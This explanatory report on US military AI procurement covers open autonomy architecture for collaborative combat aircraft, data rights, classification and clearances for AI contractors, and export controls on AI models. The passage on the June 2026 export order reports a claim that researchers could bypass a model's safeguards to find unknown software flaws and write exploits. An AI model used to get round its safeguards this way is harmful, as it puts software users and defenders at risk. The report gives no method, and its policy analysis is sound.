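The split depends on the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned design that separates flight autonomy from mission autonomy. The aircraft's maker supplies the flight autonomy software, which keeps the aircraft in the air, and a company in the pool supplies the mission autonomy software, which handles tactics. A-GRA specifies how the two exchange data and commands but lets each supplier choose how its software makes decisions. Because the two are separate, a supplier can change the tactics without altering the code that safe flight depends on. A consortium that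 includes the Air Force wrote A-GRA and a development kit for software suppliers, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*.

The government owns the rules but leaves much of the integration to the aircraft makers. The slides in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) give each maker the job of integrating mission autonomy into its own aircraft. Anduril may therefore have to install software from Shield AI or Collins while selling a competing product. The Air Force requires every supplier to comply with A-GRA continuously, which limits Anduril's power to obstruct a rival, although Anduril still knows its own aircraft better than any rival does. The arrangement is also in some tension with Hegseth's January order for open interfaces, which was meant to end such reliance on the prime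 contractor.

Flight tests in 2026 have shown that mission software can move between aircraft. In February General Atomics announced that its jet had flown with Collins's Sidekick software, carrying out commands from a person on the ground for more than four hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* reports that Sidekick and Hivemind have since each flown both General Atomics's and Anduril's aircraft. In another test, Anduril's jet began a flight under Hivemind and switched to Anduril's own Lattice in the air, according to the magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. Northrop Grumman made a similar switch between Hivemind and its own Prism on a test aircraft outside the first production contracts.

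These flights are good evidence that A-GRA works with more than one product, but weaker evidence that the Air Force could replace a supplier at short notice. The switch in the air took moments, but engineers had already tested Hivemind extensively on Anduril's aircraft, in simulation and on the hardware, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril’s YFQ-44A completes flight with dual mission autonomy software*.

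Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, a government page, claims that software can move between aircraft "in hours rather than months". In August 2025, Colonel John Dayton, who leads the Air Force group responsible for such architectures, told a conference that replacing a human-machine interface (the displays and controls a person uses to direct a system) once took four months and now took less than five hours. Taylor reports that he was describing laboratory work. Replacing an interface is a smaller job than replacing the software that chooses an aircraft's tactics.

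In April 2026 a General Atomics prototype crashed shortly after take-off. The type did not fly for about six weeks, then returned to testing with a software fix. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees fighter purchases, said the crash did not affect the decision to choose both makers. Air & Space Forces Magazine did not report whether the fix concerned flight autonomy or mission autonomy. When different companies supply the two, investigators have to establish which one needs fixing before they can say who must make the repair.

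By October the tests included teamwork between aircraft. Hivemind carried out an F-22 pilot's instructions, according to a Shield AI statement in Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. On 26 October it flew several CCA in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, a first for the programme, according to Stassis (2026), *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. Shield AI did not disclose the number or models of aircraft involved, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. The models matter because a formation that included both makers' aircraft would be a much harder test of A-GRA than a formation of one type.

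In the software competition, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI each have a first funded phase of six months. The Air Force then expects to keep one or two of them for another six months and to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027. It can still order licences from any company in the pool, and it will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs.

### Replicator and its successors

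The CCA programme has begun with two types of aircraft. The Biden administration's Replicator initiative, which aimed to increase production of drones and counter-drone systems, raised the harder problem of connecting many types. In February 2024 an official at the Defense Innovation Unit said the next stage would emphasise the software needed to connect the systems the Pentagon hoped to field over the following 18 months (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon’s Replicator effort will focus on software next*). By January 2025 the initiative faced an uncertain future (Robertson, 2025, *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*).

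Its successor, DAWG, came under US Special Operations Command in 2025. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced that a new Task Force Autonomous Warfare would absorb DAWG, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*. The Pentagon had planned to spend nearly $55 billion on DAWG, but Congress had not approved the money. Hegseth also wants a separate Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027.

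The latest public results are delivery figures from another new office, which Hegseth created in July 2026 to manage unmanned systems. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that during the year the office supplied US forces in and around the Middle East with more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 unmanned vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, which made up about 94% of the total. The office says it uses "modular software baselines", but delivery counts cannot show whether drones from different makers work together under shared control software, and no public result comparable to the CCA flights has settled that question.

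Frequent reorganisation makes a shared standard harder to maintain, because someone has to look after it for longer than any single drone stays in production. To create standards faster, Courtney proposes that technical standards from any of Hegseth's seven pace-setting projects, including the drone-swarm project, apply across the department unless a service objects within 30 days and offers a technically supported alternative. This would avoid years of committee work, but it could also turn one project's hurried choices into rules for everyone. The project's supplier would also start with a product that already complied.

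### Data rights and lock-in

**Vendor lock-in** occurs when changing supplier would cost so much or take so long that the buyer cannot readily do it. A private interface can cause lock-in because only the company that designed it knows how to connect a new part. The buyer can also be locked in if it lacks **data rights**, the legal permission to use, copy, change or share software and the documents that describe it. The Pentagon might hold a full description of an interface and still have no right to show it to a rival supplier.

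A contract that grants "government purpose rights" should in principle let every part of the department use the software, but Courtney explains that this often fails in practice. Officials who buy a commercial product tend to accept the seller's licence, which may restrict the software to certain programmes, users or computer systems. Some older contracts define the rights in terms of one service's programme, so lawyers may have to examine each contract before another service can use the model. Hegseth's order for open interfaces covers new purchases but does not change existing contracts.

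A buyer who has a copy of an AI model may still be unable to retrain it without the training data and a record of how the developer trained it. The model may also contain outside components, and Courtney notes that some publicly available models have licences that forbid commercial use. He proposes that suppliers deliver an "AI bill of materials", a file that lists where the model and its data came from, which outside components it contains and what rights the government has over each. He also proposes a standard clause that would let every part of the department use, modify, test and redeploy what it buys. He concedes that fewer suppliers would accept this clause. A company that hopes to sell the same software several times has good reason to refuse it.

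The CCA contracts offer a compromise in which the government owns the interface and the company licenses its software. Suppliers have been willing to invest on these terms, and Anduril says it developed its version of Lattice with its own money. But the Air Force's architecture slides include designs that place a "black box", a part whose inner workings the buyer cannot see, inside an open government architecture. The Air Force could replace such a part but could not repair or improve it.

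Officials present a larger number of suppliers as protection against dependence. Helfrich said the February flights proved that "we are not locked into a single solution or a single vendor", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. But more suppliers provide this protection only when they can replace one another. Suppose a system has eight essential parts, each made by a different company with a 95% chance of delivering on time. If the chances are independent, the probability that all eight parts arrive on time is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. A single company with a 95% chance of delivering the whole system on time would be safer. With two interchangeable suppliers for every part, the chance that at least one delivers on time rises to 99.75% per part and about 98% for the whole system. The advantage shrinks if both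 suppliers rely on the same cloud service or processor, because one failure could then stop both.

By this measure, the Air Force has reduced its dependence on particular contractors more for software than for aircraft. Two mission-autonomy products have flown on both jets, so they are at least partial substitutes. For the aircraft, the Air Force reopened the competition to all five original bidders and chose the same two companies it had been paying since 2024. They may have made the best offers, but they also had two years of funded development and prototypes already flying. The Air Force could likewise end up staying with its existing software suppliers after 2027. It will be free to buy from the companies that lose, but a company without orders has little reason to keep its software up to date with A-GRA and ready to fly.

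## How classified work is spread across companies

Companies that build parts of the same system need to exchange sample data, test results and warnings about faults. If any of this is classified, the government limits who may receive it, even among companies on the same project. The government must also approve each company that handles classified information, along with the employees, rooms and computers it uses for the work.

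### Who decides what is secret

Only government officials can classify new information. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which still sets the rules, gives this power to the president, the vice president, agency heads the president designates, and officials they delegate it to in writing. The information must belong to the government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control. It must also concern a listed subject, such as weapons systems, intelligence methods, or the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security.

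The classification level depends on how much harm the official expects from disclosure. Information is Confidential if disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. An official with significant doubt about which level applies should choose the lower one, and an official with significant doubt about whether to classify the information at all should leave it unclassified. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

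Officials record their decisions in a **classification guide**, which sets the level for each kind of fact in a programme. A guide for a drone might leave the aircraft's existence unclassified but classify as Secret the distance at which its camera can identify a truck. A contractor's engineer who copies that distance into a report must mark the report Secret. This is called derivative classification, because the engineer applies a decision that an official has already made.

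The company receives the instructions on DD Form 254, the "contract security classification specification". *Safeguarding classified information within industry*, a procurement rule, prescribes the form for contracts that involve classified information. The federal industrial security rule requires the form to identify the specific classified elements of the work. A company may help to draft the form and may challenge a classification it thinks is wrong. If the agency does not answer a formal challenge within 120 days, the company can appeal to an interagency panel, but it must protect the information in the meantime.

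Companies say the guidance often arrives too late. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026) draws on interviews, questionnaires and focus groups with 105 organisations in the second half of 2025. MITRE is a research organisation and did the study under a government contract. One company told MITRE that it received its guide six months after winning the work and had to rebuild everything it had designed. Others described such rework as normal. The report also gives a sample size of 6,734 companies, but this figure includes all the firms that the participating consortia and security providers represent.

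### From the programme office to a subcontractor

Suppose a programme office wants a vision model that can recognise a new type of missile launcher in satellite images classified as Secret. It hires a large prime contractor, which wants a small AI company to train the model.

The AI company first needs a **facility clearance**, the government's finding that it may have access to classified information. According to the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for its own clearance, so the programme office or a cleared contractor must sponsor it. For Pentagon work, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then assesses the application. The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager and the officials responsible for security and insider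 threats must also hold clearances. The prime contractor must be cleared to at least the level of its subcontractor, even if only the subcontractor will see classified information. A small AI company therefore cannot lead a project with a Top Secret part unless it has a Top Secret facility clearance.

DCSA also checks whether a foreign investor, lender or customer could influence the company in a way that exposes secrets or harms its classified work. The remedy depends on the investor's power:

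- If a foreign shareholder has no right to a board seat, a formal board resolution that bars the shareholder from classified information may be enough.
- If the shareholder has a right to a seat but does not control the company, the board must include at least one cleared US citizen from outside.
- If the foreign owner controls the company, it can keep a minority voice on the board under a special security agreement. The government must then usually make a separate finding before the company sees Top Secret or compartmented information.
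- Alternatively, a controlling owner can hand its voting rights to cleared US citizens whom the government approves, and the company then faces no extra limits on access.

The engineers who train the model need personnel clearances. Investigators examine each person's background, and an adjudicator decides whether to grant access. A non-citizen can receive limited access only in rare cases, for a skill that a specific contract urgently needs, and never to Top Secret or intelligence information. A company whose best vision researcher is a foreign citizen will probably have to do this job without that person.

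A company with a facility clearance needs separate approval from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) before it can store classified material, such as images, on its premises. An official must also authorise the company's computer system before anyone processes the material there.

Even then, the prime contractor may share only what the AI company needs for its task, a principle called **need to know**. During a visit, the person who discloses the information is responsible for applying this principle. The prime contractor also writes the subcontractor's Form 254 using extracts from its own, so any delay or mistake in the original affects the subcontractor's form too. If the AI company wants to publish something about the work, it sends its request to the government through the prime contractor.

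These requirements rule out some ordinary ways of developing AI. Google sent Project Maven's early images to online workers for labelling, but a company could not lawfully do that with Secret images. It has to find people with security clearances to draw boxes around objects such as trucks.

### Compartments and combined facts

A **compartment** is a body of classified information open only to people approved for it by name. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) concerns intelligence sources, methods and activities, and the Director of National Intelligence controls access to it. A **special access programme** (SAP) places extra restrictions on a particular project, such as a secret aircraft. A Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to either. In the launcher example, the AI company might see the images without learning which aircraft will carry its model.

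Officials often limit the number of places each company has for people who may enter a compartment. Contractors told MITRE that a shortage of places led to workarounds, and that places were especially hard to get for corporate staff who support several programmes. MITRE recommends that officials weigh the security risk against the needs of the mission instead of setting fixed limits.

Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified facts, under a rule known as **classification by compilation**. The Obama administration allowed this when the collection reveals a connection that the separate items do not, and that connection meets the normal test for secrecy. For example, one delivery record might show only that a base received batteries, but a hundred records together might show where the Air Force is assembling a new drone unit.

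Dividing work among companies makes such combinations harder to foresee. Ten suppliers can each hold a harmless part of a design, and the integrator who collects all ten can end up with a Secret document. No supplier can judge this from its own part, so an official who understands the whole system has to anticipate the combination and put it in the guide. Otherwise, the suppliers may send the parts to one another by ordinary email.

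### What counts as secret in an AI system

The classification rules were written mainly for documents. They are easiest to apply to training data, because a collection of images needs at least as much protection as its most sensitive image. Data collected from the web can also include leaked information, which stays classified. Under the eCFR rule, a cleared contractor must notify the security agency if an employee downloads leaked secrets. An AI laboratory that does classified work and also collects text from the web could download such documents without noticing.

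Officials cannot classify a commercial model's weights, the numbers its developer adjusts in training, merely because the model is powerful, since the company made it with its own data and money and the government does not control it. The main exception is information about nuclear weapons, which the Department of Energy may classify even if it was produced privately.

If engineers retrain the model on Secret images for a government contract, the new weights may retain traces of those images. Derivative classification applies when someone incorporates, paraphrases, restates or generates classified information in a new form, and it is unclear whether weights "restate" an image. A cautious official would give the weights the same classification as their most sensitive training data. A few Secret images among a million unclassified ones would then make the whole model Secret, and engineers cannot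 easily remove an image's traces from a trained model.

Classification by compilation, in which unclassified facts become classified when combined, matters most for test results. A single average score may reveal little. Developers need a table of scores by target, distance and weather to improve the model, but an enemy could use the same table to learn when the system fails.

A prompt that quotes a Secret report is itself Secret. Ordinary prompts can also become sensitive in combination, such as a series of questions about one harbour's tides, guards and fuel depots. If a model summarises classified reports, a trained person still has to mark the summary, because the eCFR rule requires each derivatively classified document to carry the name or identifier of the employee responsible. That person needs to know which sources were secret, but MITRE found that classification labels are often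 lost when data move between systems.

### How a commercial model reaches a classified network

In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put seven companies' AI systems on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, Noury reported in *Military Times*. An **Impact Level** is the Pentagon's grade for cloud systems. Level 6 covers secret data, and the Pentagon uses level 7 for more sensitive data.

A commercial model starts on its developer's own computers. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so the developer or its cloud host has to bring a copy of the model into a data centre approved for classified work. The copy may pass through a "cross-domain solution", a controlled gateway between networks with different security levels. Engineers then connect the model to an application and to the classified data it will use.

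An official must also accept the security risk before a system may operate. Under the framework federal agencies use, engineers grade the system's sensitivity, choose and install protections, and test them. The official bases the decision on the results. Companies told MITRE that government offices often build a new gateway when they could reuse an approved design. Some offices also ask the information's owner for separate permission to use a classified cloud that the responsible agencies have already authorised.

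The developer of a commercial service can usually study records of failures and replace the model whenever it likes. When a model runs on a classified network, its prompts and answers stay on that network. If the contract allows it, an employee with the right clearance and a need to know may examine them in an approved place. But that employee is not allowed to describe a classified failure to uncleared colleagues, who may include the people who trained the model.

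The same barrier can exist within a corporate group. A parent company and its subsidiary must each obtain their own clearance before one may share classified information with the other. Google's 2025 prototype agreement, for example, is with a subsidiary, Google Public Sector. If only the subsidiary held a clearance, researchers elsewhere in Google could not read the classified prompts on which their model failed.

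OpenAI's amended agreement reduces this problem by letting the company's engineers work inside military commands. They can watch people use the system and help correct local faults, such as a bad database connection. A fault in the model itself is harder to fix, because the people who could retrain it may need an unclassified example that produces the same error.

Developers also lose control over the timing of updates. Somebody has to bring each new version into the network, and a significant change may require a new security decision. Users may therefore have to keep using an old version whose faults the developer has already fixed elsewhere. Hegseth's order to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release will be hard to meet unless officials approve an update process in advance, rather than starting again with each model.

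The model on a classified network may also differ from the public one. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a special version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say the document was a draft and that the signed agreement omits the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. If the Pentagon does use a special version, public tests of the commercial model will be a less reliable guide to how the military version behaves.

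### Waiting times and secure rooms

DCSA publishes no processing time for facility clearances. According to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a recruitment site, the agency handles about 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete. Better data exist on clearances for individual employees, but DCSA has changed how it calculates the figures. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, counting only the fastest 90% of contractor cases. The newer figures in the table are averages for all cases, so the increase does not show that the process has slowed.

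| Approval | Latest figure | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | No published time | DCSA, cited by Jones |
| Review of foreign ownership | Commonly 40 weeks or more | Companies interviewed by MITRE |
| Secret clearance for a contractor's employee | 197 days on average | DCSA, reported by ClearanceJobs |
| Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee | 243 days on average | DCSA, reported by ClearanceJobs |
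| Room for compartmented information | No overall figure; times vary widely | Companies interviewed by MITRE |

Adjudication, which follows the investigation, takes up more than half of the wait for a personnel clearance (126 of 243 days for Top Secret and 117 of 197 for Secret). Hiring more investigators would therefore not remove the main delay. These figures may be unreliable. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, another guide on a recruitment site, the GAO found in December 2025 that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times were inaccurate and that about a third of the data were wrong by more than 20%.

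DCSA can process a company and its employees at the same time, so these waits can overlap. It can also grant temporary clearances before an investigation is complete. But a new company under foreign influence receives no access until the government accepts a remedy. If the review takes 40 weeks, the company's competitors may release several new models in that time.

The supply of secure rooms is even harder to measure. MITRE recommends that the Pentagon create a department-wide catalogue of approved rooms, which suggests that officials don't have a complete list. Pentagon policy already requires each part of the department to accept the others' approvals of rooms for compartmented information, but companies said this often fails in practice. One company may therefore build a second room while another company's room is partly empty. Some of the shortage could come from a failure to share rooms,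 which would be cheaper to fix than a lack of space.

### What compartments protect and what they hide

Compartments become more useful as more companies join a project, because each new supplier adds people who could leak secrets and computers that a spy could break into. If somebody at the AI company in the launcher example sells its files, the buyer gets the images and the model but not the aircraft's design or the plan for using it. Nobody can count the leaks that compartments have prevented or limited, so this benefit is hard to weigh against the drawbacks.

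Separating classified programmes may prevent their engineers from learning that they have the same problem. Suppose ten programmes use one commercial model in separate compartments and each runs 300 tests. A fault appears at random in one test in 1,000, and engineers investigate only after seeing it twice. Engineers on any one programme have about a 4% chance of seeing it at least twice, and the chance that this happens on at least one of the ten programmes is about 31%. If the engineers could combine the results of all 3,000 tests, the chance would be about 80%.

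The eCFR rule bars a contractor from giving classified information from one agency's contract to another federal agency without specific permission. A company that finds a classified fault while working for the Pentagon therefore cannot warn the Department of Energy on its own initiative, even if both use the same model. For similar reasons, two programmes may pay for the same tool without knowing it. An official with access to both could notice, but few people have such access because places in compartments are limited.

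Some faults can be described without revealing the classified information that exposed them. If a model misreads dates in tables, a tester can reproduce the error with invented dates and circulate an unclassified report. The Obama administration's order on classification encourages this by directing officials to put small amounts of classified information in a separate annex where practicable. This works less well when a fault appears only with a particular sensor or target, because the conditions that produce the fault are then classified.

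The system also favours companies that already have clearances. A new company needs a sponsor before it can do classified work, but it may need to see classified requirements before it can persuade anyone to sponsor it. Companies told MITRE that government offices were often unwilling to sponsor them or did not know how. A prime contractor can sponsor them instead, but it then decides which small firms enter a market where they might later compete with it.

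MITRE's evidence here comes mostly from companies that would benefit from lighter rules, so it is more reliable on where they meet delays than on which checks are unnecessary. Some of MITRE's proposals would help new firms without removing a check. The government could provide more of the secure rooms where companies read classified requirements and write their bids, and it could let companies rent approved rooms and networks from specialist providers. Renting would help only if each part of the Pentagon accepted approvals granted by the others.

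## How export controls apply to shared AI work

A company that handles no classified information may still need the government's permission to share its work, because export law limits what American companies may give to foreigners. In an AI project, the limits mostly apply to files and know-how, such as source code, a trained model or advice on fitting the model to a weapon. Sharing any of these with a foreigner by email or in conversation can count as an export.

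### Two sets of rules

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover everything on the US Munitions List, including armed drones, missiles and fire-control systems. They also cover **technical data** (the information needed to design, build, operate or repair a listed item) and software directly related to that item. An American who helps a foreigner design, modify or use a listed weapon provides a **defence service**, which needs approval even if all the information involved is already public.

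The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the dual-use rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They mainly cover commercial technology with possible military uses, but also some less sensitive military parts. The rules are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the act allows Commerce to keep a list of controlled items and require licences to export them, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. Unlisted items can usually go to most countries without a licence, but Commerce may still restrict particular buyers and uses.

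The difference matters most for work with allies. Many exports to a close ally need no licence under the dual-use rules, but under the arms rules a company needs approval for almost any foreign recipient unless it qualifies for an exemption. An American part on the Munitions List also stays under US control after an ally builds it into its own weapon.

### Classifying an AI component

Before a company shares a component, it has to answer four questions in order:

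1. What did the developers design it for? A part made for a weapon may fall under the arms rules even if the Munitions List does not name it.
2. Which list covers it? The company checks the Munitions List first, then the Commerce list.
3. Who will receive it, in which country and for what use? The recipients include the company's own foreign employees and anyone to whom a partner will pass the item on.
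4. Does the transfer need a licence, and if so, does an exemption apply?

The question about design is often the hardest for AI, because developers adapt the same model for many purposes. The arms rules leave out some parts that do the same job in civilian products, and some that their developers intended for general use. An object detector sold in the same form to farmers and the Army may stay under the dual-use rules, but a version tuned to find missile launchers through an armed drone's camera probably would not. A company that is unsure can ask the State Department for a ruling.

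### Exports inside the United States

Controlling shipments alone would leave a large gap, because an engineer can learn a design in an American office and take that knowledge home. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the law treats a company's release of dual-use technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a **deemed export** to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee.

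The arms rules are stricter. If a company shows technical data to a foreign colleague, even data that is not secret, this counts as an export to every country where the colleague is a permanent resident or has ever held citizenship. The rule applies to each person who sees the data, unlike the foreign ownership checks described earlier, which concern who controls a company.

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that, under the dual-use rules, a brief look at an item is not necessarily an export, because the viewer may not have received the technology. Potential access is not an export either, because nothing has been revealed. The rules also exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports.

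These distinctions are hard to apply to AI. The program that trains a model is source code, so letting a foreign engineer read it is an export. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues that a model's weights are the technology itself, and Harvard Law Review concludes that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release. A customer who types questions into a commercial model sees neither the code nor the weights.

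### A vision model for an armed drone

Suppose an American start-up adapts a commercial vision model to find armoured vehicles for an armed drone. One of its engineers is a former Chinese citizen who is now Canadian and works in the United States on a visa. A British subcontractor will fit the finished model to the drone's computer. None of the work is classified.

| What happens | Rules that begin to apply |
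|---|---|
| The start-up downloads a model that anyone can download | Neither regime controls the published files |
| It retrains the model on street scenes and keeps the result private | Dual-use rules, probably with no licence needed for Canada or Britain |
| The drone's maker sends specifications for the camera and computer | Arms rules for the specifications |
| The foreign engineer opens the specifications | Arms rules on deemed exports |
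| The start-up tunes the model to find targets for the drone | Arms rules for the tuned version |
| The British company receives that version, or advice on installing it | Arms rules on exports and defence services |
| The British company passes it to a supplier in Poland | Arms rules on retransfer, which require US approval |

If the start-up had bought a closed model instead of downloading a published one, the dual-use rules would apply from the start. Either way, signing the drone contract does not change the existing model's status. The arms rules take effect when the start-up receives the drone's technical data or starts building a version of the model for the weapon. The start-up therefore needs to separate its files before the specifications arrive.

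Under the dual-use rules, the engineer counts as Canadian. The arms rules also count her former Chinese citizenship, and because the State Department's policy is to refuse arms exports to China, the start-up should expect to keep her off the drone version. She can still improve the general model in separate files. But if a fault appears only with the drone's camera, her colleagues are not allowed to describe the camera to her, even in conversation. The restriction ends if she becomes a permanent resident of the United States.

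The British company may be easier to include. Britain and Australia belong to AUKUS, a defence partnership with the United States. Since September 2024, section 126.7 of the arms rules has exempted many transfers among approved companies in the three countries from individual licences. The exemption covers defence services as well as equipment and technical data. Before sending the model under this exemption, the start-up must check that both companies qualify as authorised users, that the transfer stays within the three countries, and that the model is not on a list of excluded technologies.

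The exemption would not cover a German subcontractor with the same skills. To work with one, the start-up would normally need the State Department to approve an agreement that names the parties and describes the work. The exemption would not cover the Canadian engineer either, so the start-up might be unable to show the drone's specifications to this engineer in its own office, even though it could lawfully send them to a company in Bristol.

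### The control on model weights, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025 the Biden administration added AI model weights to the Commerce list. The control covered closed models, meaning those with unpublished weights, trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), companies would need a licence to send such weights to a broad set of countries. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could deploy them without a licence, except in countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad with chips based on US technology.

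The start-up's vision model would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold, which the administration aimed at the largest general-purpose models. An allied defence company that wanted a copy of a frontier model would have been more likely to be affected by the controls, though the exception for allied companies would often have helped.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry, US partners and allies had protested against the rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, a separate policy meant to limit rivals' computing power, so the protests are weak evidence that the control on weights was itself a burden.

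Harvard Law Review dates the rule's withdrawal to this announcement, but GAO found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not completed the steps to repeal it. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight confirms in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that the repeal removed the list entry for weights, 4E091. Commerce never enforced the entry, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

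The repeal does not affect the arms rules, which still cover model weights that a company has tuned for a listed weapon. The Commerce Department can also still restrict a single company's models by letter, as it did in June 2026.

### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable is Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The order applied everywhere, including inside the United States, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

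Another US company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the model's safeguards and use it to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. CNN identified the company as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, it said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness and argued that this did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

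Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which Commerce privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) called the breadth of this order unprecedented. The public learned its legal basis on 16 June, when Bloomberg published the letter. Lutnick had cited two provisions:

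- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the dual-use rules, which allows Commerce to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The military intelligence provision fits the order poorly, because it concerns particular countries while the order covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual reason to worry about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

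The provision on emerging technology is broader, but it doesn't settle whether access to a model is an export. Users of Fable send prompts and receive answers without obtaining the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. It had also supported a bill that would let it regulate remote access, apparently assuming it lacked this power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

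Commerce's best argument may rest on **distillation**, in which a developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, the difference between using it and receiving it is less clear. But Harvard Law Review points out that the rules exclude object code from deemed exports even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it.

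Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's answer might be controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. This theory would suit a narrower order, such as one against supplying particular weapon designs. Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that they would help someone make. He also did not rely on the list entry for model weights, which was still legally in effect. That entry would have done little to restrict ordinary customers, who never receive the weights.

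On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Three days later Lutnick exempted selected partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos, but not from the one on Fable. On 30 June, 18 days after the original order, he lifted the controls on both models without settling whether access to a model can be an export.

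In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing future models and report malicious activity, according to a letter described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Neither side explained what had changed technically, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic fixed the weakness or officials came to see it as less serious. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports. Even without a formal export order, then, officials can influence who uses a new model.

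### Allied projects and open models

Export controls best protect a military AI system's valuable information when a rival cannot get it elsewhere. For the drone, such information includes the camera's specifications, images of rare targets, the tuned weights and the test results that show when the model fails. Controls do much less to protect the general ability to recognise a vehicle, because a rival can download a published vision model and adapt it.

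The Biden administration accepted this limit when it wrote the control on weights. The control excluded open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if its training had passed the threshold. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted some closed models. If open models were a year behind the best closed ones, the control could have delayed a rival by roughly a year, or less if the rival trained good models of its own.

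The dual-use rules also exempt published software more generally. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed this exemption for Fable because so many people used it. The argument seems weaker than it would be for an open-weight model, since Anthropic sold access to Fable without publishing the model itself. A developer can cut off that kind of access but can't recall weights that people have already copied.

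Arms export controls still apply when a defence contractor starts from an open model. For example, a start-up may discuss a published model with its German subcontractor, but it needs approval to help the German company turn the model into a targeting aid for a drone. The controls therefore restrict cooperation between allies on a model that a hostile government can adapt with its own engineers. They are still useful if the start-up's help would include knowledge that the hostile government lacks.

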